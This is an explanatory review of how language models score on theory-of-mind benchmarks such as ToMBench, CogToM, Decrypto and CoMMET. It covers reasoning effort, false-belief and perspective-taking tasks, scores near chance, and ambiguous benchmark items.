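In one question, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, since Jake had packed the box and written the label. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the model could already solve the problem, but not reliably. In their view, reasoning makes models more robust without giving them a new ability.

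Thinking did not help with every change. Four of the 14 questions involve objects that remain visible after someone moves them, either in a transparent container or on top of something. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin then moves it onto a suitcase. Adu should see the flower when he comes back, but Claude called this a classic false-belief task and predicted that he would look on the chest. Only GPT-5 earned any points on these four questions, with half a point on each of the two about transparent containers.

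This study is small, and Claude is the only model it tested with thinking both on and off. Claude's 3-point gain comes from six questions on which it earned half credit without thinking and full credit with it. On the standard stories, thinking made little difference because scores were already close to perfect. On a test of memory for complicated social stories, Claude scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

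### More effort can favour false beliefs

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025. One of the tests, ParaphrasedToMi, contains reworded Sally-Anne-type stories, including true-belief controls.

| Model | Effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
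| o3-mini | Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini | High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1 | Low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1 | Medium | 96.0% | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| o1 | High | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

From low to high reasoning effort, o3-mini gained 37 points on the false-belief stories and lost 37 on the controls. It apparently became more likely to assume that a character was mistaken, much as larger models do after the word "thinks". The larger o1 instead scored higher on the controls as effort increased, but even at high effort it got only about half of them right.

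On FANToM's all-or-nothing measure, o1 at high effort scored 37.9% and GPT-4o scored 11.1%, which suggests that reasoning makes some models more consistent. But o3-mini scored only 1.9% at the same setting, so training a model to reason did not guarantee consistency.

### Decrypto

Decrypto is a word game in which a model has to judge what other players know. Two teammates share four secret keywords. On each turn, one teammate, the encoder, receives a three-digit code in which each digit refers to a keyword. The encoder gives a hint for each digit, and the other teammate and an opponent, the interceptor, both try to guess the code. The interceptor doesn't know the keywords but can see the hints and codes from earlier turns. The encoder therefore has to give hints that the teammate will understand but the interceptor won't.

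Lupu and colleagues built three theory-of-mind tests into the game:

- **Representational change.** The interceptor guesses the keywords, learns the real ones, and then has to say what it thought they were before.
- **False belief.** After learning the keywords, the interceptor has to say what a second interceptor, who has not seen them, would think they were.
- **Perspective taking.** The encoder has to predict the interceptor's guess.

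The representational change and false belief tests each have a lenient and a strict version. In the lenient version, any answer except the real keywords counts as correct. Most models did well on it, and Llama 3.1-70B, which is not a reasoning model, scored slightly higher than o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The strict version requires the model to reproduce its own earlier guess, and no model did so more than 10% of the time.

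The difference was larger in perspective taking. The interceptor guessed the code on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama predicted a correct guess on nearly every turn, even the first, when the interceptor has no earlier hints and can only guess at random. The models' own knowledge of the keywords evidently affected their predictions. Stressing in the prompt that the interceptor did not know the keywords made no difference.

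Llama did worse on another measure, how often the encoder's prediction matched the interceptor's guess. But a model that always predicts the correct code will match the guess about 52% of the time without considering the interceptor's view.

GPT-4o failed in the same way, so the failure was not specific to reasoning models. The paper also compares different models, rather than one model with reasoning on and off. Its abstract describes reasoning models as "significantly worse" than older ones, which fits the perspective-taking results much better than the small differences on the other two tests.

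Reasoning models also played better than the other models in games with people. Lupu and colleagues replayed ten games between human teams and an AI interceptor, replacing one player at a time with a model. Human teams won 20% of games against DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet as interceptor and 47% against Llama 3.1-70B. When a model replaced a human teammate, teams won 17% of games with Claude and 3% with Llama, compared with 40% for the original human players. Good play depends on word associations as well as theory of mind, so a model can play well and still misjudge what its opponent knows.

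### Why the effect depends on the task

Reasoning may help when a quick reading misses a relevant fact and hurt when the quick reading was already right, which would make these results easier to reconcile. In the story about Jake's box, reasoning can help the model notice that he wrote the label himself. In a true-belief control, the character knows where the object is, and a model that keeps looking for a complication may invent one. Perspective taking in Decrypto is a different problem because the encoder must set aside information it can see, and more reasoning about the keywords won't necessarily help it do that.

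Evidence from language comprehension fits this account. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept each model's weights fixed and changed only how much reasoning it did. The test sentences included ones like "Some boys play", which most listeners take to mean that not all of them do. Logically, the sentence is also true if all of them play. In 30 of 40 open-weight reasoning models, reasoning made this literal reading of "some", or a similar reading of "or", more common. The share of answers with the everyday reading of "some" fell by 51 points in Qwen3-32B and 21 points in GPT-5, but rose in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

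Thinking tended to help when the meaning depended on context. Qwen3-8B gained 10.7 points on figurative language and 17.5 on a test of indirect answers. An output limit probably doesn't explain this contrast, because Kou and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens. The contrast may also help explain why step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy on the 200 knowledge questions about partial information in the 2024 ToMBench results. Those questions depend on words like "some" and "almost all", although they also require arithmetic.

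The effect of thinking depended on its length. When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 128 tokens, the everyday reading of "some" was 37 points more common than without thinking. After 1,024 tokens, it was 22 points less common than without thinking. Two studies of the same model could therefore report opposite effects of reasoning just because they allowed different amounts of it.

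## Which kinds of mental state do models judge well?

Recent models judge emotions, plainly stated desires and non-literal speech well. Strong and weak models differ more clearly in how well they judge beliefs. Scores also vary widely within each category. Models tend to do best when the answer is what most people would feel or do in the situation, and worse when a character has a particular reason to feel or act differently.

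The table compares people with the models that scored lowest and highest on ToMBench's English questions in 2024. Where a model's Chinese and English scores differ, the table gives both.

| Category | ChatGLM3-6B | GPT-4-1106 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 42–55% | 76% | 86% |
| Desires | 41–52% | 68–70% | about 80% |
| Intentions | 36–52% | 78–85% | 90% |
| Beliefs | 45–55% | 83–84% | 89% |
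| Non-literal communication | 39–50% | 73–84% | 89% |

GPT-4 came closest to people on beliefs. On CogToM, by contrast, Tong and colleagues found that scores varied much more between models on beliefs than on emotions, desires and non-literal communication, where most scores were 80–95%. The inclusion of old, weak models can't fully explain that variation, because the same 22 models produced the high scores in the other categories.

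### Emotions

One ToMBench story shows how an easy question can become hard. Xiao Ming receives a bicycle for his birthday, and the reader has to say whether he feels embarrassed, happy, disappointed or regretful. The answer is "happy", which a model could give just by associating birthday presents with happiness. In a second version with the same options, Xiao Ming had hoped for a computer or a new game, and the answer is "disappointed". To reach it, the reader has to compare what he got with what he wanted and give that more weight than the usual reaction to a present.

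Chen, Wu and colleagues tested typical and atypical emotional reactions with 100 questions each. On typical reactions, GPT-4-1106 scored 97% in Chinese and 94% in English, slightly above people (93%). On atypical ones, it scored only 64% and 55%, while people scored 94%. ChatGLM3-6B fell from 89% to 33% in Chinese and from 71% to 23% in English, which is close to chance.

GPT-4-1106 matched people at recognising that one event can affect two people differently (90–93%, compared with 93% for people), but it did worse on hidden emotions (79–83%, compared with 95% for people). The emotion category's average of 76% therefore doesn't reflect accuracy on most of the abilities in it.

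CogToM's questions about atypical reactions may be easier. In one, Xiaomei wins a singing competition but lowers her head and grips the hem of her clothes, and the reader only has to explain her reaction, not predict it. The right answer is that she worries a friend will be jealous or disappointed, and one wrong answer is that she has forgotten how to laugh. Questions like this could explain some of the high emotion scores on CogToM, though newer models have probably improved too. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions.

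### Desires

On ToMBench, GPT-4-1106 scored 95–100% on multiple desires, where one person wants several things, and 45–50% on discrepant desires, where two people want different things. Each ability is tested with only 20 questions, but a gap of 9 to 11 questions is too large to be explained by chance.

Some of the discrepant-desire questions may be unclear, since people scored only 70% on them. In one, Li Hua loves outdoor adventures and Wang Fang spends her weekends in a quiet library. Li Hua invites her out for the weekend, and the question is where he plans to take her. A reader could defend "hiking", because he is the one making the plan, or "library", because a considerate host would choose somewhere his guest likes.

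CogToM has a clearer test of the same ability, the Yummy-yucky task, which psychologists first used with children aged 14 and 18 months. In one item, Ayaka tastes three foods in front of you. She grimaces at the carrot and the cookie, but smiles at the broccoli and calls it delicious. Then she holds out her hand and asks for more. You love cookies and dislike broccoli and carrots, and the model has to say which food you would hand her.

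The answer is broccoli. The reader has to infer Ayaka's preference from her reactions and ignore the preference the question assigns to "you". A model that matches "enjoy eating" with "hand her" will choose the cookie.

The 22 models averaged about 60% on this task and about 95% on multiple desires. Mixtral-8x7B fell from nearly 100% on multiple desires to about 65%, and Llama 2 7B scored below 20%. Qwen-7B scored 5%, far below chance, so it probably followed a consistent wrong rule, such as choosing the food that "you" like. Ambiguous questions can't explain these failures, because the human annotators agreed on every answer.

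Models have an easier way to answer the multiple-desires task. In one story, Tom finds some money and wonders how to spend it. His aunt then offers him more money to help her pick apples. The correct answer to what he will do afterwards is "go to the store to buy things". A model can choose this by finding the option that best fits the goal mentioned at the start, without comparing two people's wishes.

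Persuasion is harder to score. ToMBench and CogToM both include a story in which Xiaohong wants to visit an amusement park and her father objects to the noise. CogToM's answer is to show him evidence of the park's noise reduction, but another option, going at a quieter time, also meets his objection. On ToMBench's 100 persuasion questions, people agreed with the official answer only about 70% of the time, and GPT-4-1106 scored about 60–65%. The model therefore has less room to improve than its distance from 100% would suggest.

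### Intentions

Intentions were among GPT-4-1106's best categories on ToMBench. It scored 84–89% on the 260 questions about why someone did or said something, while people scored 96.5% and ChatGLM3-6B scored 39–50%. In one of these questions, a man tastes his wife's cooking and asks whether they have been out of salt for a long time. The model has to recognise that he is commenting on the food, not asking about their supplies.

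GPT-4 scored lower on completing failed actions (60–75%), but people scored only 75%. ToMBench's published example is an odd test of this ability because nobody in it tries to do something and fails. Xiaohua is cooking when a friend invites him to the cinema and his sister offers to finish the meal. He hesitates, and the reader must predict what he does next.

CogToM is closer to the original psychological task. In one item, Kazuha swings a sword at some bamboo, misses and scratches a passing cat. The reader must then say how to achieve what he was trying to do, and the correct answer is to cut the bamboo with an axe. This requires inferring his goal from an action that had a different result.

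Tong and colleagues report that accuracy dropped markedly on a newer CogToM task in which a person's intention and the outcome differ in harmfulness. In the task, a doctor asks Xiao Wang to add a fluid to a patient's infusion. The question describes four versions of what happened and asks in which one his intention and the outcome differ in this way. In the correct version, the label warns of a fatal overdose and Xiao Wang adds the fluid anyway, but the fluid is harmless saline and the patient recovers. The model has to judge his intention from the label and the outcome from the fluid, then compare the two for each version, so recognizing that the story is about harm isn't enough to find the answer.

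Tong and colleagues include intentions neither among the categories with near-ceiling scores nor among those with especially variable ones.

### Beliefs

The false-belief task is the only one of ToMBench's eight tasks on which GPT-4-1106 outscored people in both Chinese (90.8%) and English (88.2%), compared with 86.8% for people. Chen, Wu and colleagues attribute this to practice with similar stories. Many false-belief stories have been published, and ToMBench's stories follow a fixed template in which one person moves something without another knowing. A model that has learned the pattern can apply it to new names and objects.

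Scores for whole stories suggest another reason. Each false-belief story has six questions, and people got all six right for 59% of the stories. If their mistakes had been spread at random, they would have done so for only about 43% (0.868⁶). Their mistakes were therefore concentrated in fewer stories, as we would expect if a student sometimes misread a story or lost concentration. GPT-4-1106 loses its lead on this stricter measure, with 59% of the stories completely right in Chinese and 53% in English.

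The earlier GPT-4-0613 was weak on the same measure. In Chinese, it answered 86.3% of individual questions correctly, almost the same as people, but it got every question right for only 27% of the stories. GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 answered more than half of the individual questions correctly but did not get every question right for any story in either language.

ToMBench divides the questions as follows. The first column of scores gives the mean of the six open-weight models in English.

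| Belief ability | Open-weight mean | GPT-4-1106, English | GPT-4-1106, Chinese | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about location | 64% | 91% | 100% | 97% |
| False beliefs about contents | 49% | 83% | 75% | 83% |
| Second-order beliefs | 30% | 91% | 98% | 81% |

The open-weight models did much worse on second-order beliefs than on first-order beliefs, but GPT-4 did not. The open-weight models' gap is partly because the first-order abilities include easy questions about where an object really is or what a container really holds. GPT-4 may be worse at reasoning about nested beliefs than its high second-order scores suggest.

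CogToM's versions of these stories show how that could happen. Xiaogang and Xiaoming find a cabbage in a handbag, Xiaoming leaves, and Xiaogang moves the cabbage to a backpack. The model must then say where each thinks the other will look. The answer is the handbag both times, because Xiaogang knows that Xiaoming missed the move, and Xiaoming doesn't know about it. A model could get both right by naming the original place whenever a question asks what someone thinks.

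This shortcut fails on CogToM's harder second-order stories because a belief changes during the story. Anna spills water on Joe's shirt and goes to find tissues. Joe dries the shirt with a handkerchief, and Anna sees him through a crack in the door, so she comes back without tissues. Before she returns, Joe thinks she believes the shirt is still wet. Once he sees her empty hands, he realises she knows it is dry. The model has to track both what Anna knows and when Joe finds out that she knows it.

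Models scored about 15 points lower on these stories and the "unexpected outcome" stories than on what Tong and colleagues call first-order tasks. Those tasks also contain second-order questions, including the two about the cabbage, so the gap doesn't show how much one extra layer of belief lowers scores. Some of the gap may come from beliefs that change or from longer stories. CogToM's annotators often disagreed about the harder stories too.

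### Non-literal communication

GPT-4-1106 scored 84.0% in English on non-literal questions (sarcasm, lies, jokes and faux pas) and 84.7% on intentions. But the chance level is higher on the non-literal questions, at about 37.5%, so GPT-4 covered 74% of the gap between chance and a perfect score on them and about 80% on intentions. ChatGLM3-6B scored 38.5% on the non-literal questions in English, no better than guessing. CogToM's chance level is 25% throughout, so guessing raised its scores less in this category.

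GPT-4-1106's Chinese score was 11 points lower than its English score, and much of the gap comes from two abilities. On false statements that the speaker sincerely believes, it scored 86% in English and 57% in Chinese. On jokes, it scored 93% in English and 73% in Chinese. The earlier GPT-4-0613 scored about 81% overall in both languages, so the Chinese questions were not simply harder.

Some of the questions about sincere mistakes can be misread. In one story, Little Chen promises to water his grandmother's flowers, forgets, and later tells her he has done it, believing that he has. The first question is whether what he says is true. A model that takes "true" to mean "sincere" will answer yes and be marked wrong, though it may understand what happened.

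Scores for whole stories show how little some models understood about faux pas. In English, LLaMA2-13B answered 58% of the individual questions correctly but answered every question correctly for just 7% of the stories. GPT-4-1106 did so for 34% of the stories in English and 46% in Chinese, and people did so for 47%. Even a high score can mislead if the expected answer is always the same, as with LLaMA2-70B in the study by Strachan and colleagues.

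### Where stronger models pull away

The next table compares GPT-4-1106 with the six open-weight models on ToMBench's English questions. The lead is in percentage points.

| Ability | Questions | Open-weight mean | GPT-4-1106 | Lead | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order beliefs | 200 | 30% | 91% | 61 | 81% |
| Irony and sarcasm | 26 | 47% | 89% | 41 | 100% |
| Multiple desires | 20 | 64% | 100% | 36 | 100% |
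| Explaining intentions | 260 | 54% | 84% | 29 | 97% |
| Hidden emotions | 80 | 56% | 79% | 23 | 95% |
| Faux pas | 560 | 59% | 75% | 16 | 80% |
| Atypical emotional reactions | 100 | 39% | 55% | 16 | 94% |
| Typical emotional reactions | 100 | 81% | 94% | 13 | 93% |
| Discrepant desires | 20 | 34% | 45% | 11 | 70% |

GPT-4's lead over the weaker models was small on both typical and atypical emotional reactions, but for different reasons. On typical reactions, the weaker models already scored 81% on average, which left GPT-4 little room to do better. This is a ceiling effect, in which a test is too easy to separate the models. On atypical reactions, GPT-4 had plenty of room to do better but still answered nearly half of the questions wrongly.

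Models score near the maximum on many of CogToM's older task types. Tong and colleagues therefore analysed the tasks that earlier benchmarks lacked, including the Yummy-yucky task, harmful intentions and the harder second-order stories. Accuracy on these tasks was spread much more evenly, and it was below 60% on a substantial share of questions.

The order of difficulty also differs from the one in child development. Children typically learn that others have different tastes well before they understand hidden emotions, but Qwen-7B scored 5% on the Yummy-yucky task and 71% on hidden emotions. Tong and colleagues suggest that models learn to imitate theory of mind from patterns in text, without the perceptual experience that children build on. That would fit the result, but a simpler possible explanation is that text contains many descriptions of people hiding their feelings and few in which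 "you" must offer someone a food that you dislike.

### Other models on the ToMBench questions

*UniToMBench* (Thiyagarajan, Parimi et al., 2025) gave ToMBench's questions to five other models. Its results show whether the pattern holds for other models, but not for other questions.

| Ability | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical emotional reactions | 91% | 92% | 68% | 75% |
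| Atypical emotional reactions | 47% | 55% | 39% | 47% |
| Multiple desires | 90% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| Discrepant desires | 95% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| False beliefs about location | 96% | 76% | 68% | 78% |
| False beliefs about contents | 81% | 76% | 54% | 65% |
| Second-order beliefs about location | 88% | 30% | 55% | 65% |
| Second-order beliefs about contents | 95% | 99% | 65% | 75% |

All four models show an accuracy gap between typical and atypical emotions, ranging from 28 to 44 points. Only GPT-4o mini shows a gap between multiple and discrepant desires, so not all models shared GPT-4's difficulty with discrepant desires. However, GPT-4o's score fell from 95% to 55% when the researchers had it take the character's perspective before answering, a method called SimToM.

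Accuracy can vary widely even within a single ability. On second-order questions, about what one person thinks another believes, GPT-4o mini scored 99% for contents and 30% for locations. A model that could reliably work out such beliefs should not show so large a gap.

The fifth model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 51% on typical emotional reactions, although its two 2023 versions scored 86% and 90% on those questions in English in the original study. A problem with answer formatting or scoring seems more likely than a real loss of ability, so these GPT-3.5 results are poor evidence about any category.

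Thiyagarajan and colleagues also wrote 1,025 new scenarios. GPT-4o scored 90% on stories in which a character changes over time and 71% on those in which several people interact. In the published example of a changing character, Aaron takes a photography course and buys a better camera. The question is how his photography develops, which a reader can answer from the events alone. In an example with several people, Tom prefers chocolate cake but thinks strawberry would be easier to make, and the question is which he would choose for a birthday. The reader has to decide which of his reasons matters more, and the official answer is strawberry.

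### Open-ended answers in CoMMET

*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more independent check. Its 591 illustrated stories are based on a booklet that psychologists use with children. A model reads part of a story, answers a question in its own words, and is often told whether it was right before the story continues. It gets credit only if it answers every question about the story correctly.

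Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro drafted the stories and pictures, people checked and corrected them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the models' answers. The table gives text-only scores for the 399 stories that a reader can follow without pictures. The story counts are inferred from the percentages.

| Category | Stories | Llama 3.2 11B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
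| Desires | 42 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emotions | 21 | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Beliefs | 105 | 55% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 84% |
| Non-literal communication with emotion | 42 | 38% | 86% | 95% | 93% | 75% |
| Intentions | 21 | 33% | 67% | 76% | 90% | 67% |
| Moral reasoning, belief and knowledge | 84 | 4% | 49% | 69% | 90% | 67% |
| Second-order belief and desire | 21 | 14% | 29% | 48% | 57% | 25% |

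Emotions and desires are again the easiest categories, and the strong models also get nearly perfect scores on simple beliefs. Their lead over the other models is largest on moral reasoning, where a model may have to judge someone who caused harm because of a false belief. Llama 4 Maverick, a newer and larger Llama model, scored only 2% on moral reasoning. The human figures are rough because some samples appear to have been as small as eight people, judging by percentages such as 62.5% and 87.5% elsewhere in the results. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report that adults sometimes overthought a story or missed a detail.

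CoMMET's near-perfect desire scores seem to conflict with CogToM's Yummy-yucky results, but CoMMET's questions are more direct. The model states a preference for an apple or chocolate, is told that Sam prefers the other snack, and must predict which one Sam will pick. It doesn't have to infer Sam's taste from his reactions. Even Llama 3.2 11B could do this, so much of the Yummy-yucky task's difficulty may come from inferring the other person's preference while ignoring one's own.

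Questions that ask for an explanation exposed more errors. In a second-order story, Leo asks his mother for a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot. The shop is noisy and she doesn't hear him. The race cars have sold out, so she buys a robot instead and tells him the toy he asked for was unavailable. Leo is sad because he thinks she means the robot, and he is surprised to find one when he opens the bag.

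The last question is why Leo misunderstood what his mother told him. The answer is that he had assumed she heard him. The most common wrong answer was that Leo believed she didn't know he had changed his mind, which is the opposite of what he believed. A model that made this mistake could still have correctly answered the earlier questions about what each person wanted. On a multiple-choice test, it might also have recognised the right explanation among the options.

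Pictures made little difference to most models' overall scores on these 399 stories. But on the stories about intentions that depend on pictures, the best model completed only 29%, while people completed 40%. In one story from the original booklet, Marie asks her father for "the big cookie". The largest one is on a shelf where he can't see it, so he will pack the medium one, the biggest he can see. Most models, including GPT-5.4, chose the largest, which fits what Marie wanted but doesn't account for what her father could see.

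## Where have all tested models scored near or below chance?

The clearest cases come from two benchmarks, ToMBench and CogToM. In early 2024, all ten models tested on ToMBench scored 27% or less on English questions about what a character could imitate, where chance is 25%. In January 2026, the 22 models tested on CogToM, the newest of which dated from late 2025, had a median score of about 20% on questions about what someone can see from another position. Other tests of knowledge have also produced low scores, but the best models beat chance on most of them.

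### The four knowledge links in ToMBench

Chen, Wu and colleagues divide ToMBench's knowledge questions into four links and report a score for each.

Perception is linked to knowledge because people may not know about something they couldn't see or hear. In one story, Xiaoli and Lilei find vests and sweaters in a cabinet. Lilei leaves, and Xiaoli moves the clothes to a box. When Lilei returns, he doesn't know where the vests are.

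ToMBench uses quantities to test the link between information and knowledge, which is that people may not know what nobody has told them. In one example, almost every letter to Laura's company contains a cheque, and five letters arrive today. Laura phones to say she has looked at three and found cheques in two. The reader estimates how many of the five contain cheques, both before and after the call. The options are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the official answer is 4 both times.

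Knowledge affects attention because people take more interest in things that are new to them. For example, Wang Lei plays with a toy car and a puzzle, then leaves while his friends play with coloured pencils. When he comes back, he sees all three toys, says "Look at that toy!" and asks for it. He probably means the pencils, which are new to him.

The last link is between knowledge and pretend play. Nobody can pretend to be something they have never heard of.

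The table gives the English scores when models answered without reasoning first. People took only the Chinese version.

| Link | Questions | Six open-weight models | GPT-3.5 (two versions) | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and knowledge | 40 | 10–85% | 80% | 100% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Information and knowledge | 200 | 23.5–42.5% | 33–35% | 44% | 49% | 75.5% |
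| Knowledge and attention | 20 | 10–35% | 20% | 45% | 40% | 65% |
| Knowledge and pretend play | 30 | 7–23% | 10–17% | 3.3% | 26.7% | 93.3% |

GPT-4 did about as well as people on the perception questions. On the information questions, random guessing would usually score between 19% and 31%, so GPT-4's 44–49% is poor but clearly better than guessing. The 20 attention questions are too few to show whether models do better than guessing. A guesser has about a 4% chance of getting at least nine right, as GPT-4-0613 did, and with ten models tested, one such score could easily be luck.

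Pretend play is different because people found the questions easy and no model did noticeably better than chance.

### The robot that has never seen a bird

In one pretend-play question, a robot called Tara lives in an underwater city with plenty of sea life but no birds or other flying creatures. Tara swings its arms up and down in a way that resembles the flapping of a bird's wings. The reader has to say what Tara is probably imitating:

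- a fish moving its fins
- a soaring eagle
- a butterfly flapping its wings
- a bat in flight

The answer is the fish. Tara can only imitate what it knows, and the other three animals fly. A model that looks for the best match to "bird wings" will choose the eagle.

GPT-4-1106 got 8 of the 30 questions right in English, and GPT-4-0613 got 1. The probability of getting exactly *k* right by guessing is

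P(*k*) = C(30, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(30 − *k*)

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from 30. A guesser gets at least 8 right about 49% of the time, so GPT-4-1106's score is what guessing would produce. The probability of getting 0 or 1 right is 0.75³⁰ + 30 × 0.25 × 0.75²⁹, or about 0.002. GPT-4-0613 was therefore probably not guessing but following something in the stories that led to wrong options.

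The other models show the same tendency. The ten models gave 42 correct answers out of 300, while guessing would give about 75. The answers are not independent, because all ten models answered the same 30 questions, but ten models guessing at random would be unlikely to do so badly.

Chen, Wu and colleagues think the models rely on associations between words. They examined ChatGLM3-6B's answer to a similar question, in which a robot on a space station without plants sways from side to side and sometimes bends down. The story compares these movements to flowers in the wind and people smelling flowers. ChatGLM3 chose "sunflowers swaying in the wind" over "a robot bending over to pick up objects". The ten words that received the most attention, a measure of how strongly each word feeds into the model's processing, differed from the ten a student picked as important. This is weak evidence, since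 it covers one small model and one question, and high attention to a word doesn't prove that the word caused the answer. The below-chance scores are better evidence that the models rely on word associations.

The English translation may have made the questions harder. In it, Tara "never understands" birds, which could mean that she has seen them and finds them puzzling. When Tong and colleagues reused the question in CogToM, they used the much clearer phrase "has never known about them". Both GPT-4 versions scored 40% on the Chinese originals, judging by their averages for the whole knowledge category. GPT-4-0613 therefore fell from 12 correct answers in Chinese to 1 in English. But people scored 93.3% on the same Chinese text, so the translation can't explain all of the models' difficulty.

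Even in 2024, the failure was not absolute, because GPT-4-1106 reached 47% in English and 67% in Chinese when it reasoned step by step.

Newer models may do much better on pretend-play questions. Several models from 2026 score above 80% on ToMBench overall, but only 30 of its questions (1%) test pretend play, so a model could fail all of them and still score that high. CogToM has 112 pretend-play questions, but its chart gives no exact scores for them. The most useful update would be a pretend-play score for GPT-5.5 or a later model.

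### Seeing the table from another side

Both tasks in CogToM's percept category require a model to infer what someone else sees from a written description of a scene. Tong and colleagues report average accuracy below 30% on these tasks.

The Picture Identification Task has 200 questions. In one, a die has pictures instead of numbers: sun (1), moon (2), star (3), cloud (4), umbrella (5) and snowflake (6). Opposite faces add to 7. You see the sun, and Zhang Qiang stands opposite you. To work out what he sees, you convert the sun to 1, subtract 1 from 7 to get 6, and convert 6 to the snowflake.

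The Spatial Construction Task has 300 questions. In the published example, four objects lie on a square table:

| | Your left | Your right |
|---|---|---|
| Far row | Water bottle | Apple |
| Near row | Pencil | Mouse |

Xiao Zhou stands on the left side of the table, Xiao He on the right and Xiao Zhao opposite you. There are three questions, one about what each person sees. The two objects on your left form Xiao Zhou's nearest row. He is facing to your right, so the far side of the table is on his left. From left to right, he sees the water bottle and pencil in that row, and the apple and mouse behind them.

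All three questions offer the same four options, the views from the four sides of the table, so a model that always gives your own view scores 0%. One that mixes up left and right gets only Xiao Zhao's view right and scores 33%. A mixture of such errors and guessing could produce a score near 20%. The paper doesn't include scores for each option, which would show which mistakes the models made.

The 300 questions come from just five templates with the objects swapped, so they provide much less evidence than 300 independent questions would. Replacing a pencil with a spoon doesn't change how the view rotates. If each template has three questions, as the example does, there are only 15 different spatial problems, each repeated about 20 times with new objects.

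The 95% margin around a score of 25% is about 5 points for 300 independent questions and about 22 points for 15. The true margin is somewhere in between, because a model may answer the same problem differently when the objects change. A median of 20% is therefore not reliably below chance. It is still strong evidence of failure, since a model that could solve 80% of such problems would almost never get only three or four out of 15 right.

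Tong and colleagues write that people agreed completely on the percept tasks, but their appendix lists 93.6% agreement, and the final reviewer found faults in 9.3% of the questions. These figures probably describe only the die questions, because the spatial questions skipped the stage in which two people answered each question independently. Still, ambiguity is unlikely to explain the low spatial scores, since anyone can check the answers by drawing the table.

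The instructions may have contributed more to the low scores. CogToM requires models to answer with a single letter and not explain their reasoning. People can picture the table or sketch it before they answer, but these models couldn't write down any steps. A model from 2025 might not fail the same questions if it could work through them first.

Tong and colleagues call perception a bottleneck for all the models they tested. They give the median and averages in the text but show individual models' results only in charts, so one or two models may have scored noticeably above chance.

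### Low scores that are still above chance

Two other CogToM tasks are hard for models, but the scores are well above the 25% expected from guessing.

In the See-Know task, the reader keeps track of who is present and awake. In one story, Kazuha shows you, Ayaka and Shogun a picture of a maple tree and says there is treasure under it. Yoimiya is in the room but asleep. Shogun leaves and Kokomi comes in. Kazuha then shows a picture of a cherry tree and says there is treasure there too. Only Ayaka heard about both trees, as you did, so she would dig under both. Shogun would dig only under the maple, and Kokomi only under the cherry tree.

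GPT-5.1 scored 62% on this task. The published counts imply about 350 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points, so guessing can't explain the score. But a model that reliably tracked who was there should do much better. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children take longer to understand.

The Synesthetic Fallacy task is about people who lack one of the senses they need to recognise something. In one story, you turn a rain stick, a seed-filled tube that sounds like rain, in front of a blind person and a deaf person. The blind person probably thinks it is raining, while the deaf person sees someone waving a stick and probably thinks it is a martial arts display.

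The 22 models averaged about 50%. They averaged more than 70% on a task about adapting a letter to what its reader knows, such as explaining snow to a friend near the equator but not to one in the far north. Tong and colleagues suggest that models learn this skill from explanatory texts, which would not help them infer what another person senses.

Some of the Synesthetic Fallacy questions have doubtful answers. In one, you cook shredded ginger with sugar, cover Xiaogang's eyes and let him smell it. The question is what dish he thinks it is. The official answer is "ginger Coke", supposedly because he would think of a more common ginger product, but ginger Coke is a drink. The actual dish, stir-fried ginger with sugar, is also one of the options, and it is hard to see why he couldn't guess it.

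Before revision, both annotators chose GPT-5.1's draft answer for only 64% of the questions. The team then revised or removed faulty questions, so the final set should be clearer. But if similar ambiguities remain, even a careful reader would score well below 100%, which would make the models' 50% less concerning.

### Knowledge that a character shouldn't have

In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (January 2026), Yang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models use facts that only the reader knows. The results include GPT-5.4, which came out later.

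The first of its two tests has 500 short stories, each followed by a question about what a character will do next. In one story, Mark throws a stick into some trees for his dog, Rufus. Rufus stops beside a badly injured person deep in the bushes and doesn't come back when Mark calls. The question is whether Mark will look for Rufus or call an ambulance. The correct answer is that he will look for Rufus, because he doesn't know about the injured person.

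The other test uses 1,000 longer stories. In half of them, the researchers rewrote an event so that a character acts on information they couldn't have. The model has to decide whether each story is consistent. Chance is 50% on both tests.

| Model | Next action | Consistent stories accepted | Faulty stories detected | Detection overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 92% | 10% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 50% | 65% | 45% | 55% |
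| DeepSeek-R1 (V3.2) | 57% | 94% | 27% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 61% | 93% | 27% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 28% | 86% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 88% | 48% | 68% |
| People | 92% | 82% | 70% | 76% |

The next-action test has 500 questions with two options each, so a guesser will usually score between 46% and 54%. Eleven of the 23 models and settings fell in this range, including GPT-4o and every version of Qwen3. The rest did better, though often only slightly. GPT-5.4's 61% is much less impressive than GPT-5.1's 62% on See-Know, which has more than two options per question. GPT-5.4 covered 22% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, while GPT-5.1 covered 49%.

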